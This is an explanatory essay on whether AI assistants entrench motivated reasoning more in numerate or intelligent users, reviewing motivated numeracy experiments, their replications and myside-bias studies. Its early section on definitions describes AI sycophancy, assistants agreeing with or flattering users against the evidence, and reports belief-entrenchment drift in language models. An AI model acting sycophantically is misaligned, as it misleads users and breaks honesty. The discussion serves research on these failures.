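# Do capable AI assistants strengthen motivated reasoning in highly intelligent users?

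## The claim and the premises it rests on

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only by a wish to be accurate. Some psychological studies suggest that people who are good with numbers are also better than others at defending what they already want to believe. AI assistants, the conversational programs that run on large language models, now write fluent arguments for almost any position on request. Together, these two premises raise the worry that assistants will entrench errors most among the people best equipped to avoid them.

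Suppose an analyst in a city's transport department has forecast that a new tram line will cover its costs within ten years. She is very good with numbers, but her forecast is wrong because her model counts as new riders many people who already pay to take the bus along the same route. A colleague doubts the forecast, and she has to answer him at a meeting on Monday. She asks an AI assistant for the best arguments that she is right. Within a minute she has a list of cities where tram ridership beat expectations, a defence of her interest-rate assumption and two real weaknesses in her colleague's own estimate. All of this is true, but none of it addresses the bus passengers, and she goes into the meeting more confident in her forecast than she was before.

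### Motivated reasoning, myside bias, sycophancy and entrenchment

The standard account of the analyst's side of this is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it. In experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. The analyst opened her chat wanting a defence, so she read everything on the list with a directional goal.

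Kunda argued that people with directional goals believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They must first build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot, they often give up the conclusion. They search memory for helpful facts and rules without noticing that the search is biased. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university recalls more of her past successes than her failures, and may develop a theory about why her personality suits academic life. An assistant that can produce a respectable justification for nearly anything might considerably loosen the limit Kunda described. This is probably the best theoretical reason to take the worry seriously, though Kunda wrote long before anyone could test it.

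Myside bias is finding, judging or producing evidence in favour of one's own existing position, whatever the cause. In the 1970s, critics of experiments said to demonstrate motivated reasoning pointed out that people might have drawn self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seemed likelier given their prior beliefs, meaning how probable they thought a claim was before the new evidence arrived. A man who has always understood that the local river floods in spring, and who dismisses a report of autumn floods, shows myside bias even if he does not care when the river floods. A patient who has no opinion yet about whether a lump is benign, but who reads only the pages on benign lumps, has a motive and no position to defend. The tram analyst probably has both a motive and a position. Nobody could tell from her answers alone how much each contributes, and the same is true of an experiment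 that records only answers.

Sycophancy is a fault in the assistant, a tendency to agree with its user, flatter them or favour their view more than the evidence warrants. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a definition now popular among researchers, which is responses that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses an arithmetic example to separate agreement from praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, an assistant that answers 5 shows sycophantic agreement, and one that tells the user he is fantastic shows sycophantic praise, whether or not it accepts his answer.

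Agreeing with a user is not sycophantic in itself, since users are often right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy, which warmth and honest agreement do not meet: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion or a claim to expertise; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined or overstating how certain something is.

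The analyst's list is a harder case, because she asked for one side. An honest assistant may write a one-sided brief on request, as a junior lawyer may. Li and colleagues do count missing alternatives among the possible kinds of damage, so a strict reader could fault every such brief. But someone who asks for one side knows that there is another. If the analyst had asked whether the forecast was sound and received the same list, that would have been sycophancy. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) separates these two cases in its tests of language models. Each prompt states a user's belief. Some prompts then tell the model to support or challenge that belief, while others ask neutrally whether a statement that fits or conflicts with it may be true. Support on instruction is obedience, so only a lean towards the belief after a neutral question is the model's own. Removing sycophancy would not stop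 assistants from writing one-sided briefs on request, and these might leave the analyst just as sure as a sycophantic answer would.

A person becomes entrenched when they grow more confident in a belief they already held, or more resistant to correcting it, without a matching gain in accuracy. If the analyst was 70% sure of her forecast on Friday and 85% sure on Monday, and the forecast is still just as wrong, she has become entrenched. She would not be entrenched if the assistant had found the bus passengers and she had fixed the model and grown confident in the new figure.

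He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, offer a statistical version, which they devised for the reasoning of language models and not of people. They define belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leanings regardless of the evidence. The test uses a property of Bayesian reasoning, which is the revision of probabilities by the rules of probability theory. Before looking at new evidence, a Bayesian cannot expect it to push her in a known direction, because if she could, she should have moved already. Write b for the probability she gives a claim and Δb for the change after the evidence. Then the average Δb should be zero whatever value of b she started from. He and colleagues fit a line through many such changes:

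Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b(prior) + error

The slope β₁ is the score, and a positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. With invented values of 0.1 for the slope and −0.05 for β₀, reasoners who start at 80% move up to 83% on average, and those who start at 20% move down to 17%. He et al. found this drift in many models, and where they could check the answers, more drift was associated with lower accuracy. The idea applies to people even if the measurements do not. One person growing surer proves little, since she may have found good evidence, but it is much more suspicious when everyone in a large group grows surer of what they already thought.

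### What "highly intelligent" means in the studies

Researchers in this area usually measure numeracy, cognitive reflection, fluid intelligence or education rather than intelligence as a whole. "Ability" is a loose term for all four.

Numeracy tests are short sets of word problems. *Diminished Returns of Educational Attainment on Numeracy Score of Latino Populations* describes a common eight-item scale that tests whether people can understand, manipulate and use numerical information, including probabilities. The best-known study of motivated numeracy, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013), used an experiment with gun-control data to argue that people who are good with numbers use the skill selectively, to protect conclusions their group favours. It gave a nine-item test to 1,111 American adults. The average score was 3.7, and the top tenth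 got seven or more right, so "highly numerate" in this study means well above average but far from genius. Kahan and colleagues also treat numeracy as partly a disposition to engage carefully with figures, not just a skill.

Three of the nine items came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test as a measure of the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. In one item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the test-taker has to work out when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47,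 though day 24 is tempting.

A person can fail these questions by never doubting the first answer, or by doubting it and then getting the arithmetic wrong. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, scored the two steps separately. They counted any answer other than the tempting one as reflection, and measured calculation as the share of those answers that were correct. Numerical ability explained why the test predicted good decisions, and reflection added no predictive power of its own. A high score may therefore mostly indicate numerical ability rather than a habit of self-criticism.

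Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new reasoning problems that depend little on schooling. Researchers usually measure it with Raven's Progressive Matrices. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a grid of abstract drawings with one missing, works out the rules that connect them and picks the piece that completes the pattern (*Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, 2026). In *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment*, subjects had ten minutes for sixteen of these puzzles and took the Cognitive Reflection Test as a separate task. Research on cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, also used a test of fluid reasoning, according to the blog post *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

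The measures overlap. For example, *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that fluid intelligence correlates positively with measures of rationality. But the measures are not interchangeable, and some partly reflect things other than ability. Years of education depend on money and opportunity, and numeracy scores also rise with social and economic status. The tram analyst would surely do well on a numeracy scale, but we don't know how she would do on Raven's matrices, and a result about people who excel at one may not hold for people who excel at the other.

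### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the worry comes down to this:

1. People reason towards conclusions they want to reach.
2. Abler people do so more, or do so more effectively.
3. Assistants supply support for the user's side.
4. That support firms up the user's belief without making it more accurate.
5. It does so most in able users.

The first premise is fairly well supported, if we leave open how much of the bias comes from wishes and how much from prior beliefs. The second has two readings. "More" means that able people show a larger bias, while "more effectively" means that they want the conclusion no more than anyone else but argue for it better. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, explain how arguing better is supposed to produce a larger bias: people who reason more should be better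 at producing arguments for the side they favour and at rejecting challenges to it, and so should end up the most polarised. Their large American study did not find that pattern.

The third premise is trivially true when the user asks for a one-sided case and the assistant writes it. How often assistants favour the user's view without being asked has to be measured. There is already evidence against the fourth premise, since *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that using an AI made people's choices less polarised on average.

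The fifth premise does not follow from the second, though it is easy to assume once one has accepted the second. Given Kunda's limit, skill helps motivated reasoners because it helps them build the justification they need. If an assistant will build that justification for anybody, the people who gain most are those who could not have built it themselves, just as a pocket calculator is most useful to people who are bad at arithmetic. Assistants would then narrow the gap between able users and everyone else, and the worry would apply mainly to less able users.

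On the opposing account, an able user may ask sharper questions, discard the weak arguments that would have embarrassed her and work the rest into a case that no colleague can easily take apart. The effects of her skill and the assistant would then multiply each other. Both accounts are compatible with the first four premises. The fifth could be true even if the second were false, because able people might be no more biased than others when they work alone but more biased when they have help. Studies of numerate people reading tables by themselves therefore cannot settle whether the fifth premise is true, however well they replicate. The blogger Sean Goedecke warns readers not to feel immune to sycophancy "just because we can laugh at the silliest examples". That is sound advice, but the fifth premise requires able users to be affected more than others.

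### Amplification and differential amplification

Amplification means that people show more bias with the assistant than they would without it. Differential amplification means that this increase is larger in people of high ability than in people of low ability.

Suppose researchers show people tables of policy data. A table is concordant if its correct reading agrees with a person's political identity, and discordant if it conflicts with that identity. Someone who reads 60% of concordant tables correctly and 50% of discordant ones has a bias of 10 points. The figures here and below are invented.

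| Invented scenario | Group | Bias without assistant | Bias with assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification only | Low scorers | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Amplification only | High scorers | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Differential amplification | Low scorers | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Differential amplification | High scorers | 10 | 20 | +10 |

The high scorers' change minus the low scorers' change is 0 points in the first scenario and 8 in the second. If the groups are equal in size, the average bias rises by 5 points in the first and 6 in the second. The two scenarios would be hard to tell apart in a study that reported only the average, although only the second supports the worry.

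How biased each group is without an assistant is a separate question from how much an assistant increases that bias. If an assistant raised high scorers' bias from 4 points to 9 and low scorers' from 10 to 12, the differential amplification would be 3 points, but the high scorers would still be less biased. If an experiment finds that numerate people are more biased but nobody in it used an assistant, it has not shown amplification of either sort.

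The "without" column also needs care, because people without an assistant can still find help justifying what they want to believe. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, joshdmay uses Dan Williams's phrase "a marketplace of rationalizations" to describe how writers and academics tell audiences what they want to hear in exchange for attention and clout. The tram analyst could have spent her weekend reading a columnist who agreed with her or running slanted web searches. The assistant has amplified her bias only if it leaves her more biased than those sources would have.

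The question is whether capable AI assistants strengthen motivated reasoning more in highly intelligent users than in other users. If assistants added five points to everyone's bias, that would be a good reason to change the assistants, but the effect would not depend on the user's intelligence.

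## Do numerate people read political data with more bias?

One experiment did much to popularize the idea that more capable people are more prone to motivated reasoning. Kahan and colleagues circulated it as a working paper in 2013 and published it in *Behavioural Public Policy* in 2017. They measured participants' numeracy and asked them to read a table of four numbers.

### Four numbers and a skin cream

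The polling firm YouGov recruited the 1,111 American adults and ran the study online in April and May 2013. Some of them read about a new cream for skin rashes. Because rashes can clear up or get worse without treatment, the researchers in the story had given the cream to one group of patients and withheld it from another. After two weeks they counted how many in each group had improved. One version of the invented results is below, though participants saw only the four counts, not the totals or percentages.

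| | Rash got worse | Rash got better | Total | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. The right method is to compare proportions. Of the people who used the cream, 223 out of 298 (75%) got worse, compared with 107 out of 128 (84%) of those who did not, so the cream helped. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that two shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Both start with 223, the number that stands out. It is about three times the 75 treated patients who got better and twice the 107 untreated patients who got worse, and either comparison makes the cream look harmful. But the first leaves out the untreated patients, and the second ignores that the treated group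 was more than twice as large.

Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that 223 users got better and the correct answer was that the cream did harm. The remaining participants read about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Their table had rows for cities with and without a ban, and columns for the number of cities where crime rose or fell over the next year. Some of them also saw the column headings swapped. Each participant saw one of these four versions, chosen at random.

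Swapping the headings is what makes the experiment informative. When 223 stands under "increase in crime", a correct reading shows that the ban reduced crime, which is concordant for a typical Democrat and discordant for a typical Republican. With the headings reversed, the Republican gets the welcome answer. The arithmetic is identical, so if Democrats do better on one version and Republicans on the other, the difficulty of the sums cannot be the reason. (What people already believed about gun laws could be, and that explanation needs a separate treatment.)

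### Two predictions

Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations of why the public stays divided over questions that scientists have studied. The first, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree because they understand evidence poorly and rely on quick, intuitive judgments. If so, political bias in reading the gun table should shrink as numeracy rises, because numerate people can see what the data show even when they dislike the result.

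Kahan and colleagues favour the identity-protective cognition thesis, which starts from incentives. One citizen's opinion about handguns has no effect on the crime rate, but if her friends and colleagues regard it as disloyal, she may lose their trust, and perhaps some of her income. She therefore has a reason to believe what her group believes. Kahan and colleagues even call this individually rational, though they think the result is disastrous when everyone does it.

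If the thesis is right, numerate people should beat everyone else on concordant tables, where the correct answer suits their politics, and have little or no advantage on discordant ones, where it doesn't. The political gap should therefore be widest among them. For example, a numerate Republican who sees 223 under "increase in crime" would conclude from the shortcut that the ban raised crime. That suits him, so he would stop there and get the answer wrong. If the headings were swapped, the shortcut would suggest that the ban worked, so he would look again, work out the proportions and discover that it failed. A less numerate Republican would be just as unhappy with his first impression of the swapped table, but he would not work out that it was wrong.

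A third possibility was that numeracy would make people more accurate without changing the size of the bias. Neither thesis predicted this, but most later studies point that way.

### What the first experiment found

The task was very hard, and across its four versions 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. When the table was about skin cream, numeracy helped, but mostly near the top of the scale. The table was read correctly by 48% of people who scored in the upper half and by 75% of those who got at least seven of the nine numeracy questions right. Politics made no meaningful difference to the skin cream results. When the table was about guns, the share of these top scorers who read it correctly fell to 57%, and politics made a large difference.

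To measure that difference, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the answers of committed liberals and conservatives who had three or seven numeracy questions right. Predicted accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on concordant tables than on discordant ones for those with three right, and the gap was 45 points for those with seven. The additional 20 points are the motivated numeracy effect. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of concordance depends on numeracy.

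The 20 points come from numeracy helping partisans much more when they liked the correct answer. When the answer was welcome, a high-scoring conservative was 21 points more likely to find it than a low-scoring one, and a high-scoring liberal 32 points more likely. When it was unwelcome, the same advantages were only 3 and 11 points, and the margins of error around both included zero. On average, numeracy added about 27 points on concordant tables and 7 on discordant ones. Numerate partisans therefore come out as more biased even though they read unwelcome data no worse than other people did, and if anything slightly better. That is a milder finding than the popular claim that clever people are simply better at fooling themselves.

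The 20-point estimate was also imprecise. Its margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true figure could have been as low as 4 or as high as 36. The model's interaction coefficient had a z-score of 2.17, slightly above the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more on numeracy, and about half of those saw a gun table, so roughly 55 people were split between two versions of the table and two political camps. The "low" scorer in the comparison had three right answers, which was close to the sample average.

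Kahan and colleagues also found a result they had not predicted. A person of average numeracy and moderate politics was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the answer was that crime had risen. They suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a handgun ban to fail. So even in the founding experiment, expectations about guns seem to have shaped answers in a way that party loyalty does not explain.

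### Surveys of science literacy

Several earlier and later findings seemed to fit this pattern. In 2012, Kahan, Peters and colleagues reported that Americans with more science literacy and numeracy were more divided over climate change and nuclear power than other Americans. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found something similar in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Respondents with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over stem-cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. There was little polarization over genetically modified food or nanotechnology.

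These correlations are weaker evidence than the table experiment because surveys record what people believe, not how they came to believe it. A well-informed conservative and a well-informed liberal may have read different newspapers for twenty years, and each may have reasoned fairly from what they read. Well-informed people probably also know better which position their party holds, and that alone would bring their answers closer to the party's. In the experiment, everyone reads the same four numbers, only one answer is correct, and random assignment determines which side's views that answer supports.

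Even so, numeracy was not randomly assigned. Numerate participants may have followed politics more closely or held firmer views about guns, and the design cannot separate the effects of those traits from the effect of numeracy.

Kahan had some experimental support from a different test of ability. In another 2013 study, which Kahan and colleagues cite, people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more inclined than low scorers to credit evidence when it favoured their political side. The evidence was not numerical, and a casual reader could easily miss its political meaning, so the high scorers may simply have been more likely to notice it. Kahan and colleagues accept that noticing was part of it, but they think the high scorers then also used their reasoning selectively.

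### Attempts to repeat the result

Kahan and Peters reported in 2017 that they had replicated the effect in a new and larger American sample. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that a replication by the same laboratory is weaker evidence than one from elsewhere. Nurse and Grant, who were outside that laboratory, replicated the effect with Australian participants and a table about climate change.

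Counts of the other replications differ. Connor and colleagues list two more successful American replications, by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, both from 2018. Stagnaro and colleagues mention neither, and count one independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. Part of the trouble is that people use the term "motivated numeracy" in two ways. Connor and colleagues say that they reproduced it in their own mostly British sample. In that sample, people read data about immigration policy more accurately when the answer suited their worldview, but the interaction with numeracy, which gives the effect its name, was far from significant (p = 0.72 with one measure of worldview and p = 0.87 with the other).

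Their study was not a strong test, though. They had planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half that number. Participants got an average of 5.4 of the seven numeracy questions right, so the scale can hardly have separated good reasoners from excellent ones. Everyone also spent about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, and there was no comparison group that skipped the research.

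The most common result is a political bias of about the same size at every level of numeracy. *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake* (Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) found this in Swedish adults who were given tables about refugees and crime. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of these Swedes were right when the correct answer fitted their ideology and 51% when it did not, and that more numerate people were no more biased. It describes the same outcome in an American study by Baker and colleagues (2020), who gave each participant several political tables instead of one. Stagnaro and colleagues also list a study of financial incentives and COVID-19 data by Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) among the failures.

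Gustafsson and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own in Britain. Their political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Ideology shifted the answers in the expected direction, and numeracy did not make the shift larger. This null result is weak evidence because the main analyses kept only people who scored strongly high or low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. That left about 320 people in each experiment, a small sample for detecting an interaction among four variables.

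Numerate people lost part of their advantage when the topic was political. In the first experiment, high scorers' accuracy fell from 89% on the skin cream table to 68% on the prayer room table, and in the second it fell from 85% to 75%. Low scorers' accuracy did not fall significantly in either experiment. Kahan and colleagues had seen the same drop among their top scorers, so this part of the original result holds up fairly well. The drop does not by itself show motivated numeracy, because low scorers were right only about 40% of the time on the skin cream table and had little accuracy to lose. Someone can also do worse on a political table because she answers carelessly or relies on a hunch about the topic, without favoring her own side any more than other people do.

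Two of the American studies raise questions about what the task measures. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, used Kahan's numbers and topics with 1,000 people. Bias did not increase with numeracy when they sorted participants by party and ideology, but it did when they sorted them by what they had predicted about the effect of gun control. The same thing happened with the skin cream, which has nothing to do with political identity. A numerate person who expected the cream to cause rashes was more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that result, and less likely when it showed the opposite.

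That result would be important if it held up, because it would attribute motivated numeracy to expectations rather than group loyalty, but there are reasons for caution. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and they registered the study only after collecting data from 429 participants. Political outlook was only weakly related to views on gun control in their sample (a correlation of 0.24), so sorting people by party was a poor way to identify those who would dislike the answer. In two of the four versions, the more numerate participants were less accurate than the rest, which is hard to explain if people were basing their answers on the numbers.

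The other study, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), gave Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine in October 2020. Democrats and Republicans did not read the tables differently, although the researchers had expected them to. Numeracy did not increase partisan bias, but the study provides little evidence about how the two interact, because it found no partisan bias to increase and numeracy did not even predict who got the answer right.

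The topic did predict the answers. One table, meant to be politically neutral, compared how often COVID-19 patients and influenza patients had a dry cough. When the table showed the cough to be more common with COVID-19, 84% of participants read it correctly. When the headings were swapped, 91% got it wrong. Nearly everyone apparently answered based on what they had heard about COVID-19.

Two further studies fit neither column neatly. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of all. Yu and Opfer report that it found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy, while Stagnaro and colleagues class it as mixed. Stagnaro and colleagues also class as mixed *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether people are more likely to misread information in favour of their ideology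 when they rely on their feelings. The smallest test, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), found a general bias but no sign that numeracy increased it. With 55 participants, it could easily have missed such an increase, and *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a post on the website of Kahan's research project, uses the paper as an example of how the evaluation of replications goes wrong.

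In the table below, the last column records whether the advantage of concordant over discordant data grew with numeracy.

| Study | Year | Country | People | Topic | Did the bias grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 2013 | US | 1,111 | Gun control | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 2017 | US | 1,596 | Gun control | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 2017 | US | 55 | Politicised data | No |
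| Nurse and Grant | 2020 | Australia | 504 | Climate change | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | 2020 | US | 1,202 | Several, including guns and climate | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 2020 | Mostly UK | 746 | Immigration policy | No |
| Persson and colleagues | 2021 | US | 3,000 | Gun control | Not in general |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | 2021 | Sweden | 1,207 | Gender quotas, immigration | Mixed |
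| Lind and colleagues | 2022 | Sweden | 1,015 | Refugees and crime | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 2022 | US | 1,500 | COVID-19 | No, and no bias by party |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2023 | US | 2,355 | Five political topics | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 2024 | US | 1,000 | Gun control | Not by party, but yes by prior attitude |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 2025 | UK | 974 and 1,004 | Muslim prayer rooms | No |

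Counting rows is a crude way to combine studies because it gives a test with 55 people the same weight as one with 3,000, and a weak null result the same weight as a strong one. Still, most of the tests with large samples failed to find the effect, and two of the three clear successes come from the laboratory that proposed it.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), a different sort of study, suggests the same answer. It separated the overall size of people's bias from its direction. More numerate people were less biased overall, and numeracy did not change how strongly people's attitudes predicted the direction of their bias.

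### The dispute about samples

Kahan and Peters responded to the early failed replications in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017). They argued that researchers need a large sample that reflects the range of ordinary Americans to detect the effect. Many replications used convenience samples, made up of whoever signs up, often through a website that pays people for small tasks.

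The objection is fair. Yu and Opfer recruited through such a site, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their participants were 53% Democrats and only 21% Republicans, and the average numeracy score was 4.7 out of nine, a full point higher than in the original study. An interaction between politics and numeracy is hard to detect in a sample with few conservatives and few people who struggle with numbers. People who take paid online surveys may also have seen the trick questions on numeracy tests before, which would make their scores a less accurate measure of ability.

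Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC draws at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. They also consulted one of the original authors, who confirmed that the panel was representative enough. Their sample was twice the size of the original, and they registered the analysis in advance. By Kahan and Peters's own standard, this sample was at least as good as the original, which Kahan and colleagues describe only as "nationally diverse".

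In January 2022, each of the 2,355 participants was randomly assigned one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their position on it and answered nine numeracy questions. Then they read a table comparing cities that had and had not adopted a policy. The table used the same four numbers as Kahan and colleagues' study, and the correct answer was again assigned at random.

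People showed a political bias. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer was concordant with their politics (p < 0.001). Numerate people were more accurate, as expected, but the interaction between numeracy and political concordance was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point for each step on the numeracy measure (p = 0.94). Accuracy rose with numeracy at almost the same rate for concordant tables (a slope of 0.111) and discordant ones (0.110). In the original experiment, the slope for discordant tables was close to flat.

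The result was much the same for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, and it varied little by topic. On gun control, where the effect should have been easiest to find, the concordant advantage was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. This fits the science comprehension thesis, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.089). On taxation, the interaction was in Kahan's direction but was also not significant (p = 0.069). With five topics tested, two weak results in opposite directions look more like noise than a real pattern for either subject.

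Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether prior beliefs could be hiding the effect. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed, but adjusting for this reduced the political advantage only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Numeracy did not change the influence of prior beliefs either (p = 0.80). This conflicts with what Yu and Opfer found a year later, but Stagnaro and colleagues had the larger and more representative sample, so their answer is the safer one for now.

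Stagnaro and colleagues had no skin-cream version, so they could not check whether numerate people lose part of their advantage when a table is about politics, as they did in the original American study and in both British experiments. They may lose some of it, and by the same amount whether the table's result is welcome or unwelcome.

The second premise of the argument about AI assistants loses its best-known support, at least if it means that abler people are more biased. The evidence on numeracy now favours a bias of about the same size at every level of skill. Numerate people read more tables correctly than others do, but their skill does not protect them from bias towards the answers they would like.

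### When the table is easier to read

Whether the bias appears seems to depend partly on how much work it takes to interpret the table. In their second experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues showed people the same problem twice, adding percentages next to the counts the second time. The first time, 64% of participants high in authoritarianism answered correctly when the data linked prayer rooms to more extremism, but only 31% did when the data linked them to less. With the percentages shown, the figures were 64% and 62%. The bias almost disappeared because these participants accepted the unwelcome answer more often.

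In the first experiment, participants had instead received a written explanation of how to do the calculation, with the percentages worked out. That reduced the bias only slightly, perhaps because many people did not read it closely. Neither experiment included a group that tried the problem again without help, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Simpler numbers are not enough by themselves, since the partisan bias largely remained when Baker and colleagues made the sums easier.

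These results fit Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. A reader who has to work out 223 divided by 298 can stop early and keep her first impression, but the answer is much harder to miss when she is shown 75% and 84%. The results also suggest why numeracy might matter less than Kahan and colleagues supposed. Their account depends on numerate people calculating when they dislike their first impression and stopping when they like it. If many numerate people either always do the division or never do it, numeracy will raise accuracy equally on both kinds of table.

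All of these experiments test one narrow skill, choosing between two answers about invented data. Participants usually gain nothing by being right and never have to defend their choice. Someone who reads tables no more selectively than other people might still build a better case for her side in an argument. Ballarini and Sloman came closest to testing this when they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Numerate participants were then more likely than others to choose the correct answer even when it contradicted their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman concluded that numerate people had been biased in producing their answers but not in weighing reasons for them, but the study had only 55 participants, too few to settle the question.

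## Does intelligence help people argue against themselves?

The worry about assistants could still be justified, despite the failure of motivated numeracy, if intelligent people are better than others at arguing for their own side. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to write down their reasons and counting how many support each side.

### Counting reasons for and against

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes twelve experiments that the psychologist David Perkins finished in 1986. (The journal editor who finally published the report thinks it may contain the first use of the term "myside bias".) Participants gave a quick yes or no to a disputed public question, such as how to fund schools or whether a nuclear freeze would affect the risk of world war, and then wrote down every thought they had about it. Judges counted each participant's lines of argument for and against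 their own answer. Perkins had picked questions on which common knowledge offers many arguments for both sides, so a lack of available objections would not explain a short list.

In one of Perkins's experiments, 20 high-school students gave an average of 3.5 reasons for their own side and 0.7 for the other. They also took the Quick Word Test, a short vocabulary test that serves as a rough measure of IQ. Students with higher scores gave more reasons for their own side but no more for the other. Perkins concluded that they had "invested their intelligence in buttressing their own case". He then checked essays he had collected for other experiments and found the same pattern, less strongly, among 99 college, graduate and law students, but not among 36 high-school students.

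| Sample | Correlation of IQ score with own-side reasons | Correlation of IQ score with other-side reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 high-school students, before prompting | 0.53 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| The same students, after prompting | 0.64 | 0.40 (not significant) |
| 99 college, graduate and law students | 0.37 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| 36 other high-school students | Not significant | Not significant |

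Perkins had already published on informal reasoning in 1985, and a 1991 chapter he wrote with Michael Farady and Barbara Bushey made this contrast well known. It is often cited as proof that clever people are more biased, but these samples are weak evidence for so strong a claim. With only 20 students, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.7. The larger group mixed college freshmen with students at a prestigious law school. The law students averaged 4.1 reasons for their own side and the freshmen 2.4, while both averaged 0.9 for the other side. The law students probably also had the best vocabularies, so part of the correlation may reflect who goes to law school.

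Whether high scorers are more biased also depends on what "more biased" means. Suppose a high scorer writes down five reasons for her view and one against it, and a low scorer writes down three for and one against. The high scorer's list is more lopsided, with 83% of her reasons supporting her view compared with 75% for the low scorer, but both thought of one objection. Whether the high scorer ends up further from the truth depends on what she does with the two extra reasons, which the counts don't measure.

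### What happens when someone asks for the other side

After the 20 students had run out of ideas, an interviewer pressed them for more with questions that would fit any topic, asking for reasons on the other side and setting quotas for how many to find. The students added an average of 4.9 reasons against their view and 3.8 in favour, which raised the other side's share of the list from about 16% to 45%. When the students picked the two strongest arguments against their own position, about three in four were ones they had thought of only after prompting.

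So the students could have found good objections from the start but had not tried. Intelligence may have helped once they were asked to try, since the correlation between IQ score and other-side reasons rose from −0.18 to 0.40, though in a group this small the rise could be chance. Knowing rules for good thinking did not help in the way that being asked did. Students who could list more of these rules gave a smaller share of other-side reasons at the start, even though the rules were sensible and a quarter of the students had recommended weighing pros and cons.

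A milder request worked less well in another experiment, where 20 students read and heard an instruction to give as many reasons as possible on both sides. Other-side reasons rose from 0.8 to 2.0, and own-side reasons fell slightly.

Opinions changed much less than the lists did. Only three of the 20 students who worked with the interviewer changed their answer. Of the rest, four became more confident and one became less confident. Students with higher IQ scores were less likely to shift (a correlation of −0.55), and when they did, they tended to become surer of their original view (0.69). If this held up, listing objections might be a poor way to reduce bias, because able people may come away feeling that their view has passed a test. But the correlations depend on the eight students who shifted, so they justify little more than running a bigger experiment.

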